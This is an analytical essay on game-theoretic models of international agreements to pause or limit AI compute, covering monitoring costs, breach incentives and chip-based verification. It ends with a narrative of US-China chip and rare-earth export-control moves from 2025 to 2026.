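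Rivals for a single prize did worse in the experiment reported in *Vendettas* (Bolle, Tan and Zizzo, 2014). Two players each started with some probability of winning the prize and could attack each other's chances. Attacking brought no immediate gain, so self-interested players should have left each other alone. Instead, retaliation led to the worst possible outcome in two thirds of cases. Negative emotions played an important part, and players were less aggressive when they had time to cool off. An earlier version of the paper (Bolle, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) put that share at 60 to 80 percent and found that it made no difference whether the players started with equal chances.

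These vendettas escalate rather than cycle. If both sides believe that only one can win, an AI race is more like this experiment than a public good game.

The experiments don't test van Damme's remedy directly. Punishing somebody in a public good game costs the punisher money, whereas the victim in van Damme's equilibrium profits from punishing. The players were also individuals acting for themselves, while a government has a cabinet and advisers who may slow an angry response, and voters who may demand one.

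### Deals that are easier to keep and harder to reach

So far the parties have only had to keep an agreement, and caring more about the future always helped them do so. Fearon argued that the same patience makes an agreement harder to reach. In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each state what the chosen deal provides. While they bargain, the lack of an agreement harms both. The bargaining ends when one state accepts the other's preferred deal.

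An agreement holds if neither state would gain by secretly breaking it until the other notices and ends cooperation for good. Let a be what a cheat earns per year, c its yearly cost once cooperation has collapsed, and z its yearly payoff under the deal. If the state discounts the future at a yearly rate r, it keeps the deal as long as the time the other side needs to detect and answer a breach is at most

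(1/r) × ln((a + c)/(a − z)).

Suppose a state gets 1 a year under the deal it prefers and 0 under the other. Each state loses 5 a year without an agreement, and a state gains 10 by cheating. The table shows how the discount rate affects both parts of the problem.

| Yearly discount rate | Longest detection time at which a state keeps the worse deal | Average delay before agreement |
|---|---|---|
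| 20% | 2.0 years | 6 months |
| 10% | 4.1 years | 1 year |
| 5% | 8.1 years | 2 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles both numbers. A state that cares more about the future values having the better deal for many years more highly and loses less by waiting. It would hold out indefinitely unless its opponent were also less likely to give in, so in equilibrium both hold out longer. The chance that they agree within a year is 63 percent at a discount rate of 10 percent and 39 percent at a rate of 5 percent.

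These delays come from the equilibrium with the most waiting, and in others one state may give in at once. The bargaining is also simpler than in real life, since the states can't split the difference. If they could offer any division and knew how much each would lose by waiting, they would usually agree immediately, as in Rubinstein's model. Fearon replies that uncertainty can bring the delay back. A state that loses little by waiting holds out to prove it, and when waiting does less harm, it has to hold out longer to be convincing. He acknowledges that bargaining theory is inconclusive here, because other models with uncertainty predict that delay disappears when waiting does little harm.

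Whether a deal lasts also depends on its terms. With a discount rate of 10 percent, a deal that gave each state 0.5 a year would hold even if cheating took 4.6 years to detect, instead of 4.1. Equal terms are harder to undermine because every state has something substantial to lose if the deal collapses. However, a state that suffers more without an agreement will accept worse terms, so the deals that last may favor the state that would suffer least without one.

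Fearon also found that states agree sooner if the benefits of cooperation will last only a short time, because there is less to fight over. Two governments might therefore settle on a one-year limit on training compute more easily than on a permanent one. But they would have to bargain again when it expired, and near the end of the year either government would have less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

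If governments expect that no deal could be enforced, they have no reason to bargain seriously over terms. Fearon expects them instead to discuss monitoring, sign vague agreements for other political purposes or not negotiate at all. So the negotiations we can observe are mostly those where the parties already think they could keep a deal. This may be why studies of past talks often find more argument over terms than fear of cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, found little sign that such fear hampered the economic negotiations at the Bonn summit of 1978. Such cases don't show that cheating would be a minor problem in an AI agreement, because the governments that feared it most might never have begun to negotiate.

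## Models of an agreement to limit AI compute

Fearon's formula treats the time needed to detect a breach as fixed, but governments can shorten it by paying for more monitoring. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks whether two rival powers would pay for enough monitoring to make a pause in AI development hold. One power, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower. Under the agreement, both stop research that makes AI more capable and continue research that makes it safer.

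### The moves and payoffs in Gan's model

At a review date, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. If only one advances and the monitoring reveals this in time, the other can restart its own program or keep waiting.

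In Gan's example, each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the resulting AI at another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both advance, while a country that advances alone gets all of it. A catastrophe would wipe out both values. Its probability is 10 percent if nobody advances, 20 percent if one country does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

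| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan chose the numbers as an illustration and acknowledges that the values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence.

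A country that discovers a breach in time gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. If the probability of catastrophe in a race were above 53 percent, rather than the assumed 40 percent, the country would rather wait, and no amount of monitoring would deter its rival. Greater fear of a race similarly turned the prisoner's dilemma into Chicken.

### How much monitoring the countries need and will pay for

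Let m be the rate at which monitoring uncovers a breach, in findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. A breach stays hidden for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). A country that breaches therefore expects

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)).

It has no reason to breach if this is at most 2.5, which requires e^(−mw) to be at most 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms gives the minimum level of monitoring:

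m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w.

Each country gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, and each unit of m reduces that gain by 27. A country will therefore accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The minimum m does not exceed this maximum only if the response window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so the countries need only 0.032 findings a month to deter a breach. At that rate, a breach has a 32 percent chance of being discovered within the window. That is enough because a country gains only 0.7 from a successful breach and loses 1.5 if the breach is discovered.

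But if a country breached anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it. The lower level of monitoring would therefore do little to reassure a government that doubts its rival will make this calculation.

In the inspection game, the parties went round in a circle because the government could save money by ending inspections once the developer complied. Here the countries pay for monitoring before they decide how to act, so neither can cut it afterwards. But even after both have signed and paid, it is still an equilibrium for both to advance, because a country that expects its rival to advance gets a payoff of 1.0 by advancing too and less on average by pausing. A pause can hold in this model, but the countries may not settle on it.

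### Why the response window shrinks during a pause

The follower catches up through its own research and through diffusion, which is learning from the leader's work. Diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but it slows as the gap narrows because it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

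During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. A secret program that starts one year into the pause would therefore do research twice as fast as one that starts when the pause does, and a program that starts after two years would do it four times as fast.

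In a simplified version of the model with constant research speed, the follower catches up in ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the initial ratio of diffusion's contribution to that of the follower's own research. With u at 3.9 and δ at 13.3 percent, that is 12 months. Doubling the speed of the follower's own research halves u and reduces the time to 8.2 months, and doubling the speed again reduces the time to 5.1 months. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up during the breach, the times are 8.61 and 5.74 months.

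| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Payoff from pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing without an agreement is worth 1.0, so after two years the burden of protecting the pause exceeds the countries' gain from it. Cooperation can be supported until month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months. The leader is then as far ahead as it was on the first day, so an observer who looked only at the two countries' AI systems would see no reason for the agreement to fail.

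### What moves the date

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries need a window of 3.45 months and can keep cooperating through month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a secret program could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, they need a window of 13.8 months, which they don't have even at the start. The cost of monitoring would therefore matter a great deal for the five-year pause between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed.

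The last date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if either a country needs two months to restart its program after a finding or compute doubles every three months instead of every six. A compute ceiling that also limited the number of chips would therefore keep the window from shrinking, whereas Gan's pause leaves both countries free to keep building data centers.

An agreement between near equals is harder to keep. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it needs little help from diffusion and catches up in 4.4 months, so the pause can never be sustained at the baseline cost. The leader might also cheat by advancing in secret. Gan's main example assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond, but if growing compute shortens this window too, cooperation can end at month 12.4.

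The countries can gain time by agreeing to do the same amount of safety research. Gan estimates that this would reduce the risk of catastrophe under a long pause by about a third. In the example, the risk falls from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, the pause becomes more valuable, and the countries can sustain cooperation through month 25.5.

The results also depend on the danger of a race. The probabilities of catastrophe in the payoff table are lower than those in Gan's own simulation of AI development, where a race leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time. With the simulated risks, a country that discovers a breach during the first six months would rather wait than race, so something other than the threat to restart would have to hold the agreement together during that period. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but it can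 then support the pause only until month 10.4. In a milder simulation, where a race is catastrophic 28 percent of the time, the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation ends almost at once. Month 18.9 is therefore a result for one set of invented payoffs, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

### Why this model cannot show a cycle

In Gan's model, a country that leaves the pause can't return. If its rival finds the breach in time, both race to the end, and if the rival finds it too late, the breach succeeds. Gan assumes both outcomes are final and doesn't solve for repeated renewals or renegotiation. The model can therefore show whether a pause holds at a given date, but not a cycle of pause, breach, race and new pause.

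To represent that cycle, the model would need a move that lets racing countries stop and sign again. It would also need payoffs for each period, because the existing payoffs cover everything up to the final outcome and can't be added up over several rounds. The model would also need a reason for breaches to happen, because no country gains from a breach when there is enough monitoring. False alarms could start a race without any breach. If monitoring produced a false alarm in 1 percent of months, the chance of at least one before month 18.9 would be about 17 percent.

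Gan's equations for research suggest another way in which pauses and races could alternate. A pause shortens the response window, but racing can lengthen it again because the leader pulls further ahead. Suppose both countries race for one month when the window falls to 6.89 months, and the payoffs and the cost of monitoring stay the same. The equations then give a new window of about 8 months, so another pause is worthwhile. It can last between four and five months before the window is too short again.

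The countries could repeat this cycle of threats and counter-moves without anyone breaking an agreement. They couldn't do it forever, because each month of racing brings the leader closer to the model's endpoint, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. With each repetition, they would have more compute and more capable AI.

The prospect of a new pause would also weaken the current one, as the prospect of a pardon did under renegotiation. Suppose a country caught breaching the pause can expect a short race and then another pause, and that this is worth 1.6 instead of 1.0. Deterring a breach then requires ln(1.6/0.9)/w, or about 0.575/w, findings a month. If refusing an agreement is still worth only 1.0, the countries need a window of 10.4 months, and the first pause fails before month 6. If countries that refuse the first pause can also expect a later one, refusing is worth 1.6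 too. They will then pay so little for monitoring that they need a window of 17 months, so the first pause never begins.

Gan's fixed payoffs may also make the later stages of a pause seem more secure than they would be. The payoff of 2.5 is for a pause that lasts, but the pause in the example stops being supportable about halfway through its planned 36 months. A government that foresaw this in month 12 would value the pause less and might leave earlier. The countries could instead agree to pause for slightly less than 12 months, so that the follower would still be behind at the end even if it had broken the agreement undetected. But to renew the pause, the leader would have to be confident that the follower hadn't spent most of a year advancing in secret.

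In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader during the pause still loses the race after the scheduled restart, because the leader's research is much faster. A follower would gain the 3.2 only if it could use its temporary lead, for example by weakening its rival before the restart.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interests

In Gan's model, countries need monitoring because each would otherwise prefer to cheat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when states would prefer to keep a moratorium on superintelligence even without monitoring. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Uncontrolled superintelligence harms both states by an amount C, which can exceed anything they could gain by winning.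 The model sets the chance of this catastrophe at 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

A state that pauses in this model can still win, but racing improves its chances. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, s the 85 percent chance that a winner that raced avoids catastrophe, and σ the uncertainty about the technology. Racing gives a speed advantage of B = (1 − s)/σ. Pausing is then the best response to a rival that pauses if

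C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1,

and to a rival that races if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to three capability gaps, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. In each pair, the first number is the lowest C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses, and the second is the lowest C at which it pauses if its rival races.

| Capability gap | Leader's thresholds | Follower's thresholds | Stable outcome if C is 2 |
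|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 | Both pause, or both race |
| 0.1 | 0.4 and 4.3 | 2.8 and 13.4 | Both race |
| 0.2 | 0 and 1.4 | 3.6 and 16.4 | Leader pauses, follower races |

If catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, evenly matched states are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call Trust. With a small gap between the states, the follower prefers to race even if the leader pauses, so the leader races too. They call this Preemption. With a larger gap, which they call Subversion, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to pause and avoid the risk of racing, but the follower still races. In a fourth situation, Safe Harmony, catastrophe is so bad that both states pause. A smaller winner's advantage makes a moratorium easier to sustain. With W at 0.7, evenly matched states could sustain a mutual pause if C were 0.8.

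One-step responses can't go round in a circle in this model. A circle would require one state to want to match its rival's choice and the other to want to do the opposite. Only q differs between the states in the formulas for the two thresholds, so if the second threshold is higher than the first for one state, it is higher for the other too. The two states therefore can't have opposite aims.

A cycle becomes possible if the capability gap changes over time. Suppose C stays at 2, the gap grows when both states race, and it shrinks when only the follower races. The leader pauses when the gap exceeds about 0.17, the follower catches up, and the leader races again until the gap is wide enough for another pause. Roussel and colleagues list a game with a sequence of moves as future work. Such a game would need a rule for how the gap changes and an assumption about whether the leader looks ahead,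 because a farsighted leader might not pause if it expected to lose its advantage.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control, C, is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These show greater concern, but they don't measure C. A government could found a safety institute whether it put C at 1 or at 5, yet in the evenly matched case a C of 1 leads to a race and a C of 5 makes a mutual pause possible. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

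### Sabotage as the one-shot equilibrium

States may also attack each other's AI projects, which neither of these models includes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, so one-step responses end there and can't cycle.

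Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hoped that the threat of sabotage would keep states from bidding for dominance. In Root's first game, the countries carry out the sabotage, because each is better off doing so whatever the other does. This result holds only if both have a form of sabotage worth using. Mazarr doubts that physical attacks would be worth using, though covert interference with training runs might be.

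Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" made possible by AI breakthroughs, and each addition makes competition and instability worse. Repetition alone is therefore an unreliable basis for cooperation, since a country that may face a disarming weapon next year has little reason to be patient. The conditions for cooperation improve only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. As in Roussel and colleagues' model, the states have to fear the technology more than they fear each other.

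In a repeated version, countries could in principle cycle between restraint and sabotage. To predict such a cycle, we would have to know how quickly each country rebuilds and whether it can still retaliate.

### Verifying limits or building them into chips

Chips could help enforce an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposal to attach a secure processor to each advanced AI chip. The processor could prove to other countries what the chip had been used for, or prevent the chip from performing certain computations.

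In their model, two powers can keep an agreement or secretly break it, and the victim of a breach abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning the race that follows a breach is worth V, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If D is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and P is the first violator's chance of winning otherwise, the agreement is stable when

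V × (1 − D) × P < 1.

| Value of winning (V) | Probability of catastrophe (D) | Agreement is stable if the violator's chance of winning (P) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Aarne and Petrie regard the first row as reasonable but note that the result is sensitive to V. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that V might be high because costs that seem large today may look trivial to a state that expects AI to give it enormous power and wealth. Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe may also make the agreement look more stable than it is. A state would probably rather lose to a human rival than perish, and if losing were worth something, a breach would be less risky.

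In a *verification-based agreement*, the chips report how they have been used but don't block anything. A party can leave suddenly, but its rival can respond just as quickly, which keeps P close to 50 percent. In a *ruleset-based agreement*, the chips block prohibited work, such as training a model above a certain size that hasn't passed safety checks. They accept new rules only if all, or a large share, of the member states have signed them. To leave, a state has to produce unrestricted chips or find a way to disable the controls.

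Built-in limits are harder to break, but a hidden flaw could make a breach more rewarding. A state that discovered how to unlock its chips could start racing while its rival's chips were still restricted. Suppose the violator's chance of winning is 60 percent under verification and 80 percent if it alone can unlock its chips. With V at 1.5 and D at 10 percent, breaking the verification agreement is worth 0.81, and breaking the agreement with built-in limits is worth 1.08. Only the verification agreement is stable, which is why Aarne and Petrie expect verification to be the more stable option if it works well.

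If a verification-based agreement collapses, however, both sides can immediately use all their chips to race. The danger of such a race helps deter a breach, but it also makes any mistake more harmful. Built-in limits would slow the collapse, unless either side had already found a way around them.

Both types of agreement require control over the supply of chips, because a state could build a secret data center with chips that lack the secure processor or that it has tampered with. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one finished chip in every thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one. Inspections wouldn't catch chips that went missing afterward, so Aarne and Petrie also propose tracking shipments and requiring chips to have operating licenses that expire.

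Aarne and Petrie's model has no cycle because the agreement ends when one side detects a breach. But they treat joining an agreement as the same kind of choice as staying in one, so their stability condition can also show when a cycle might occur. With the values in the first row, a state that found a flaw in its chips might leave when its chance of winning rose above 74 percent. If its rival caught up before the race ended, that chance could fall below 74 percent, and both might sign again. They could repeat this each time one of them gained a temporary advantage.

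Trust would be hard to restore, because finding one secret data center would raise suspicions about others. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a violator could compensate by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. The parties would then resume the same limits under stricter terms, and the next breach would be easier to detect.

Built-in rules could also create new opportunities for threats. If the rules expire unless member states renew them, a state whose signature is needed can refuse to sign until it gets a concession. Once it signs, everyone is back where they were until the next expiry date. If three members decide by simple majority, any two could make demands of the third in the same way.

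One remedy is a fallback set of rules that lets ordinary uses of the chips continue when the members disagree. Another is a *ratchet*, which lets the members loosen the rules but never tighten them. The rules then can't cycle, because nobody can restore a limit once the members have loosened it. But the members also couldn't tighten the rules if the technology proved more dangerous than expected, so the initial limits would have to be strict.

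## Threats and counter-moves over AI chips and model releases, 2025 to 2026

Since November 2025, the United States and China have kept some of their toughest export controls on hold, and each control returns unless the government that suspended it renews the suspension. The American controls limit sales of chips and other technology to Chinese companies. The Chinese controls limit sales of rare earths (17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons) and other minerals that chipmakers need. No outside power can make either government renew. The two governments reached this arrangement after two rounds of tightening in one year.

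### Two rounds in 2025

The exchange has no clear starting point. In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for President Joe Biden's new limits on chip exports, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

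In April 2025, President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most American imports, and China began requiring licenses for exports of seven rare earths. The US government also told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier limits. According to a Romanian news report, Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*, the loss of Chinese rare-earth magnets forced Ford to close a plant in Chicago.

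Both governments then backed down. In Geneva in May, the United States agreed to cut its new tariffs from 145 to 30 percent for 90 days, and China agreed to cut its own from 125 to 10 percent for the same period. In June, China's commerce ministry said it would approve exports of controlled goods that met its conditions, and that the United States would cancel several restrictions in return. In July, Nvidia announced it would resume H20 sales because the American government had promised it licenses.

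The second round began on 30 September 2025, when the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the Affiliates Rule. The United States keeps lists of foreign organizations that can't receive certain American goods without a license. The rule extended these restrictions to any company in which listed organizations own 50 percent or more, to stop them from buying the goods through subsidiaries.

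On 9 October, China announced controls on five more rare earths and, for the first time, on some products that other countries make with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares the controls on foreign-made products to long-standing US controls on foreign products that contain US semiconductor technology. After China's announcement, Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from November.

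Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended its October controls for a year, along with the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and shelved the 100 percent tariff. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) adds that China agreed to issue general licenses for several minerals. *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the core of the deal as trading the Affiliates Rule for the rare-earth restrictions.

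### Chip sales during the truce

In December 2025, the Trump administration went further and approved sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. A congressional committee revealed that by the end of May 2026, the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance also gave feedback on the conditions. The Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft, Nvidia asked its Chinese customers for their views, and its lawyer passed these on to US officials.

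China was slow to accept the concession. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese authorities had told customs agents not to let the H200 in, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch. A government that wants its own chip industry to grow has reason to limit such imports, because they take sales from domestic manufacturers and leave the country more exposed to another cut-off.

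Smaller moves continued throughout the truce. In June 2026, the United States issued guidance on AI chip exports. Beijing criticized it, but the lawyers consulted for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) thought it clarified existing rules more than it added new ones. The same month, China put 10 American companies on its export-control list and restricted 46 from government procurement. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) described these measures as a return to tit-for-tat. Neither side ended the suspensions over these moves.

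### What happened when the suspensions ran out

The suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and China's October controls were due to end around 10 November 2026. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, they also agreed to improve communication about the risks of AI. Their governments announced a dialogue on the subject.

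The United States and China both kept to the schedule. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the Affiliates Rule suspended until 10 January. On 9 November, China extended the suspension of its October controls to the same date. It also kept its export restrictions on 16 American organizations suspended for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

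A week later, on 16 November, the United States extended its controls to rented computing power. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centers abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for the chips rose in Malaysia, Singapore and neighboring countries as sales to China fell. Under the rule BIS announced, data centers anywhere in the world would need a license to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from such chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

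The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for many buyers headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

China could lose a lot of computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centers abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. On 17 November, the day after BIS announced the rule, shares in the Chinese AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent at their lowest, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*.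 Investors apparently expected the restriction to hurt Chinese developers and help the companies trying to replace American chips.

China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* reported. China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the gallium ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The 2024 notice's ban on exports to the American military stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

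The next day, the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* reported that the tariff could double if trade talks collapsed. On 30 November, US agencies warned American companies that doing business in China had become riskier, and China announced export controls on certain humanoid and other legged robots, starting on 29 December.

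In early December 2026, the truce is barely holding. The Affiliates Rule and China's October controls are suspended until 10 January, and the gallium ban until 27 January. The American rule on rented computing power is in force. China's April 2025 license requirements for seven rare earths are also in force, according to Global Rift. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Did the exchange return to an earlier state?

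Whether the bargaining goes in a circle depends on what counts as the same state. We can call a government's position *tight* if its last major step on chips or minerals added controls, and *eased* if that step suspended or relaxed them.

| State begins | United States | China | Position (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a license for the H20 | Requires licenses for seven rare earths | Tight, tight |
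| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Has promised to approve exports | Eased, eased |
| 30 September 2025 | Publishes the Affiliates Rule | No change | Tight, eased |
| 9 October 2025 | No change | Announces controls on more rare earths and on foreign products | Tight, tight |
| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule | Suspends its October controls and the gallium ban | Eased, eased |
| November 2026 | Restricts rented computing power | Extends its suspensions | Tight, eased |

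Under this coding, the exchange has returned to an earlier state three times. Both sides' positions were tight in April 2025, eased in July, tight again in October and eased again in November. In November 2026, the United States was again the only side to have tightened.

The governments have alternated between tightening and easing controls, but if a state is instead the full list of controls in force, they have never returned to an earlier state. China didn't remove the April 2025 license requirements when it suspended the October controls. Chinese companies could buy the H200 under the second truce but not under the first, and since November 2026 their suppliers have needed a license to rent them large amounts of advanced computing power abroad.

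A coarse coding is better for predicting the next move only if the parties respond the same way each time a state repeats, and China did not. In 2025, China announced new controls nine days after the United States published the Affiliates Rule. The same position recurred in 2026 when the United States announced the rule on rented computing power, but eight days later China extended its suspension of the gallium ban instead of adding controls.

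China may have held back because it didn't yet know how much harm the new rule would do. Zhou Mi, a researcher at its commerce ministry, said the response would depend on the effect on Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The article also reports that Xi wants stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, but could still escalate if the next American restriction went further.

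An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thinks that bringing back the rare-earth controls would also have destroyed the truce. In the graph model's sequential test, a sanction counts only if the party imposing it ends up better off. China's restraint suggests that retaliating over this rule failed that test, at least for now. American officials may conclude that they can add another restriction of about the same size without losing access to Chinese minerals. If Zhao is right, they could then learn where China's limit is only by going past it.

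### How the governments got back to a truce

In the licensing example, one party makes each move around the circle, and the move immediately improves that party's position. The United States and China tightened their controls that way in 2025, but they eased them jointly. Each suspended its controls in exchange for the other doing the same, so neither had to go first. Brams's theory of moves does not include joint moves like this, but the theories of coalitions do.

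The exchange therefore looks more like a repeated game in which the parties cancel their punishments. By 10 November 2025, the Affiliates Rule had been in force for about six weeks, and China had announced its October controls only a month before. A government that expects retaliation to last only a few weeks has less to fear from imposing the next restriction. The American rule of November 2026 is consistent with this reasoning, although it also had other causes.

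The truce also differs from the theory of moves, in which the parties stay in a state by declining to move. The Affiliates Rule returns automatically unless BIS acts, as the law firm Dechert explains in *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), and China's suspensions also have end dates. If both governments do nothing until the end of January, the main controls of October 2025 and the older gallium ban will be back in force.

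Parties lose less by breaking a truce when it has less time left to run. Suppose a truce is worth 3 a month to a government, and a new restriction would gain it 10 but end the truce. If the government values every month equally, a truce with a year left is worth 36, so the government doesn't impose the restriction. With two months left, the truce is worth only 6, and the government imposes the restriction unless it expects another extension. The actual truce had just shrunk from a year to two months when the United States restricted rented computing power.

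China also had two months left but held back, so the end date alone can't explain what the two governments did. China may have expected another extension, or thought it would gain less than the United States by acting. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what both governments expected, which their public statements may not reveal because they are part of the bargaining.

Their bargaining power may also change over time. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed within 10 months. If China believed him, it would have reason to use its rare earth controls before they lost their effect. But it could also suspect that he was exaggerating to make China's threat look weaker.

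### Where the coding is open to dispute

According to National Law Review, BIS says its ban on supplying chips "for an entity" in China has covered rented computing power since 2023. If so, the November 2026 rule partly restated an old prohibition, and the United States tightened less than the table implies. But BIS hadn't enforced such a prohibition, and companies had built data centers on the assumption that they could serve Chinese customers. This theory defines a state by what the parties actually do, so the rule changed the state. The June guidance raises the same question, since it changed less in practice if the lawyers were right.

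Moves that ease restrictions are also hard to code. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China had extended a suspension but had not ended its system of export controls. A license requirement can be a formality or close to a ban, depending on how fast officials issue the licenses. During the truce, American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly and in smaller quantities than expected. If China was holding back shipments on purpose, its position was already partly tight before November 2026, and the United States may have seen its own moves as a response to a breach.

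China's robot controls raise the opposite problem. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called them tit-for-tat for July's American restrictions on foreign robots, while China's commerce ministry cited national security. China announced the controls two weeks after the American rule on rented computing power, so they could also have been a milder response to that rule. If we count them as one, both positions became tight again on 30 November. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggested that China is systematically controlling technologies in which its companies play a key role. If so, China might have restricted the robots whatever the United States did.

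The American move may not have been a response to China's government either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman. According to press reports, US authorities suspected her of having links to Chinese intelligence. China denies that she was a spy. Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, said this controversy drove the new rule. Trump then pressed Nvidia to bring Huang back, and it did.

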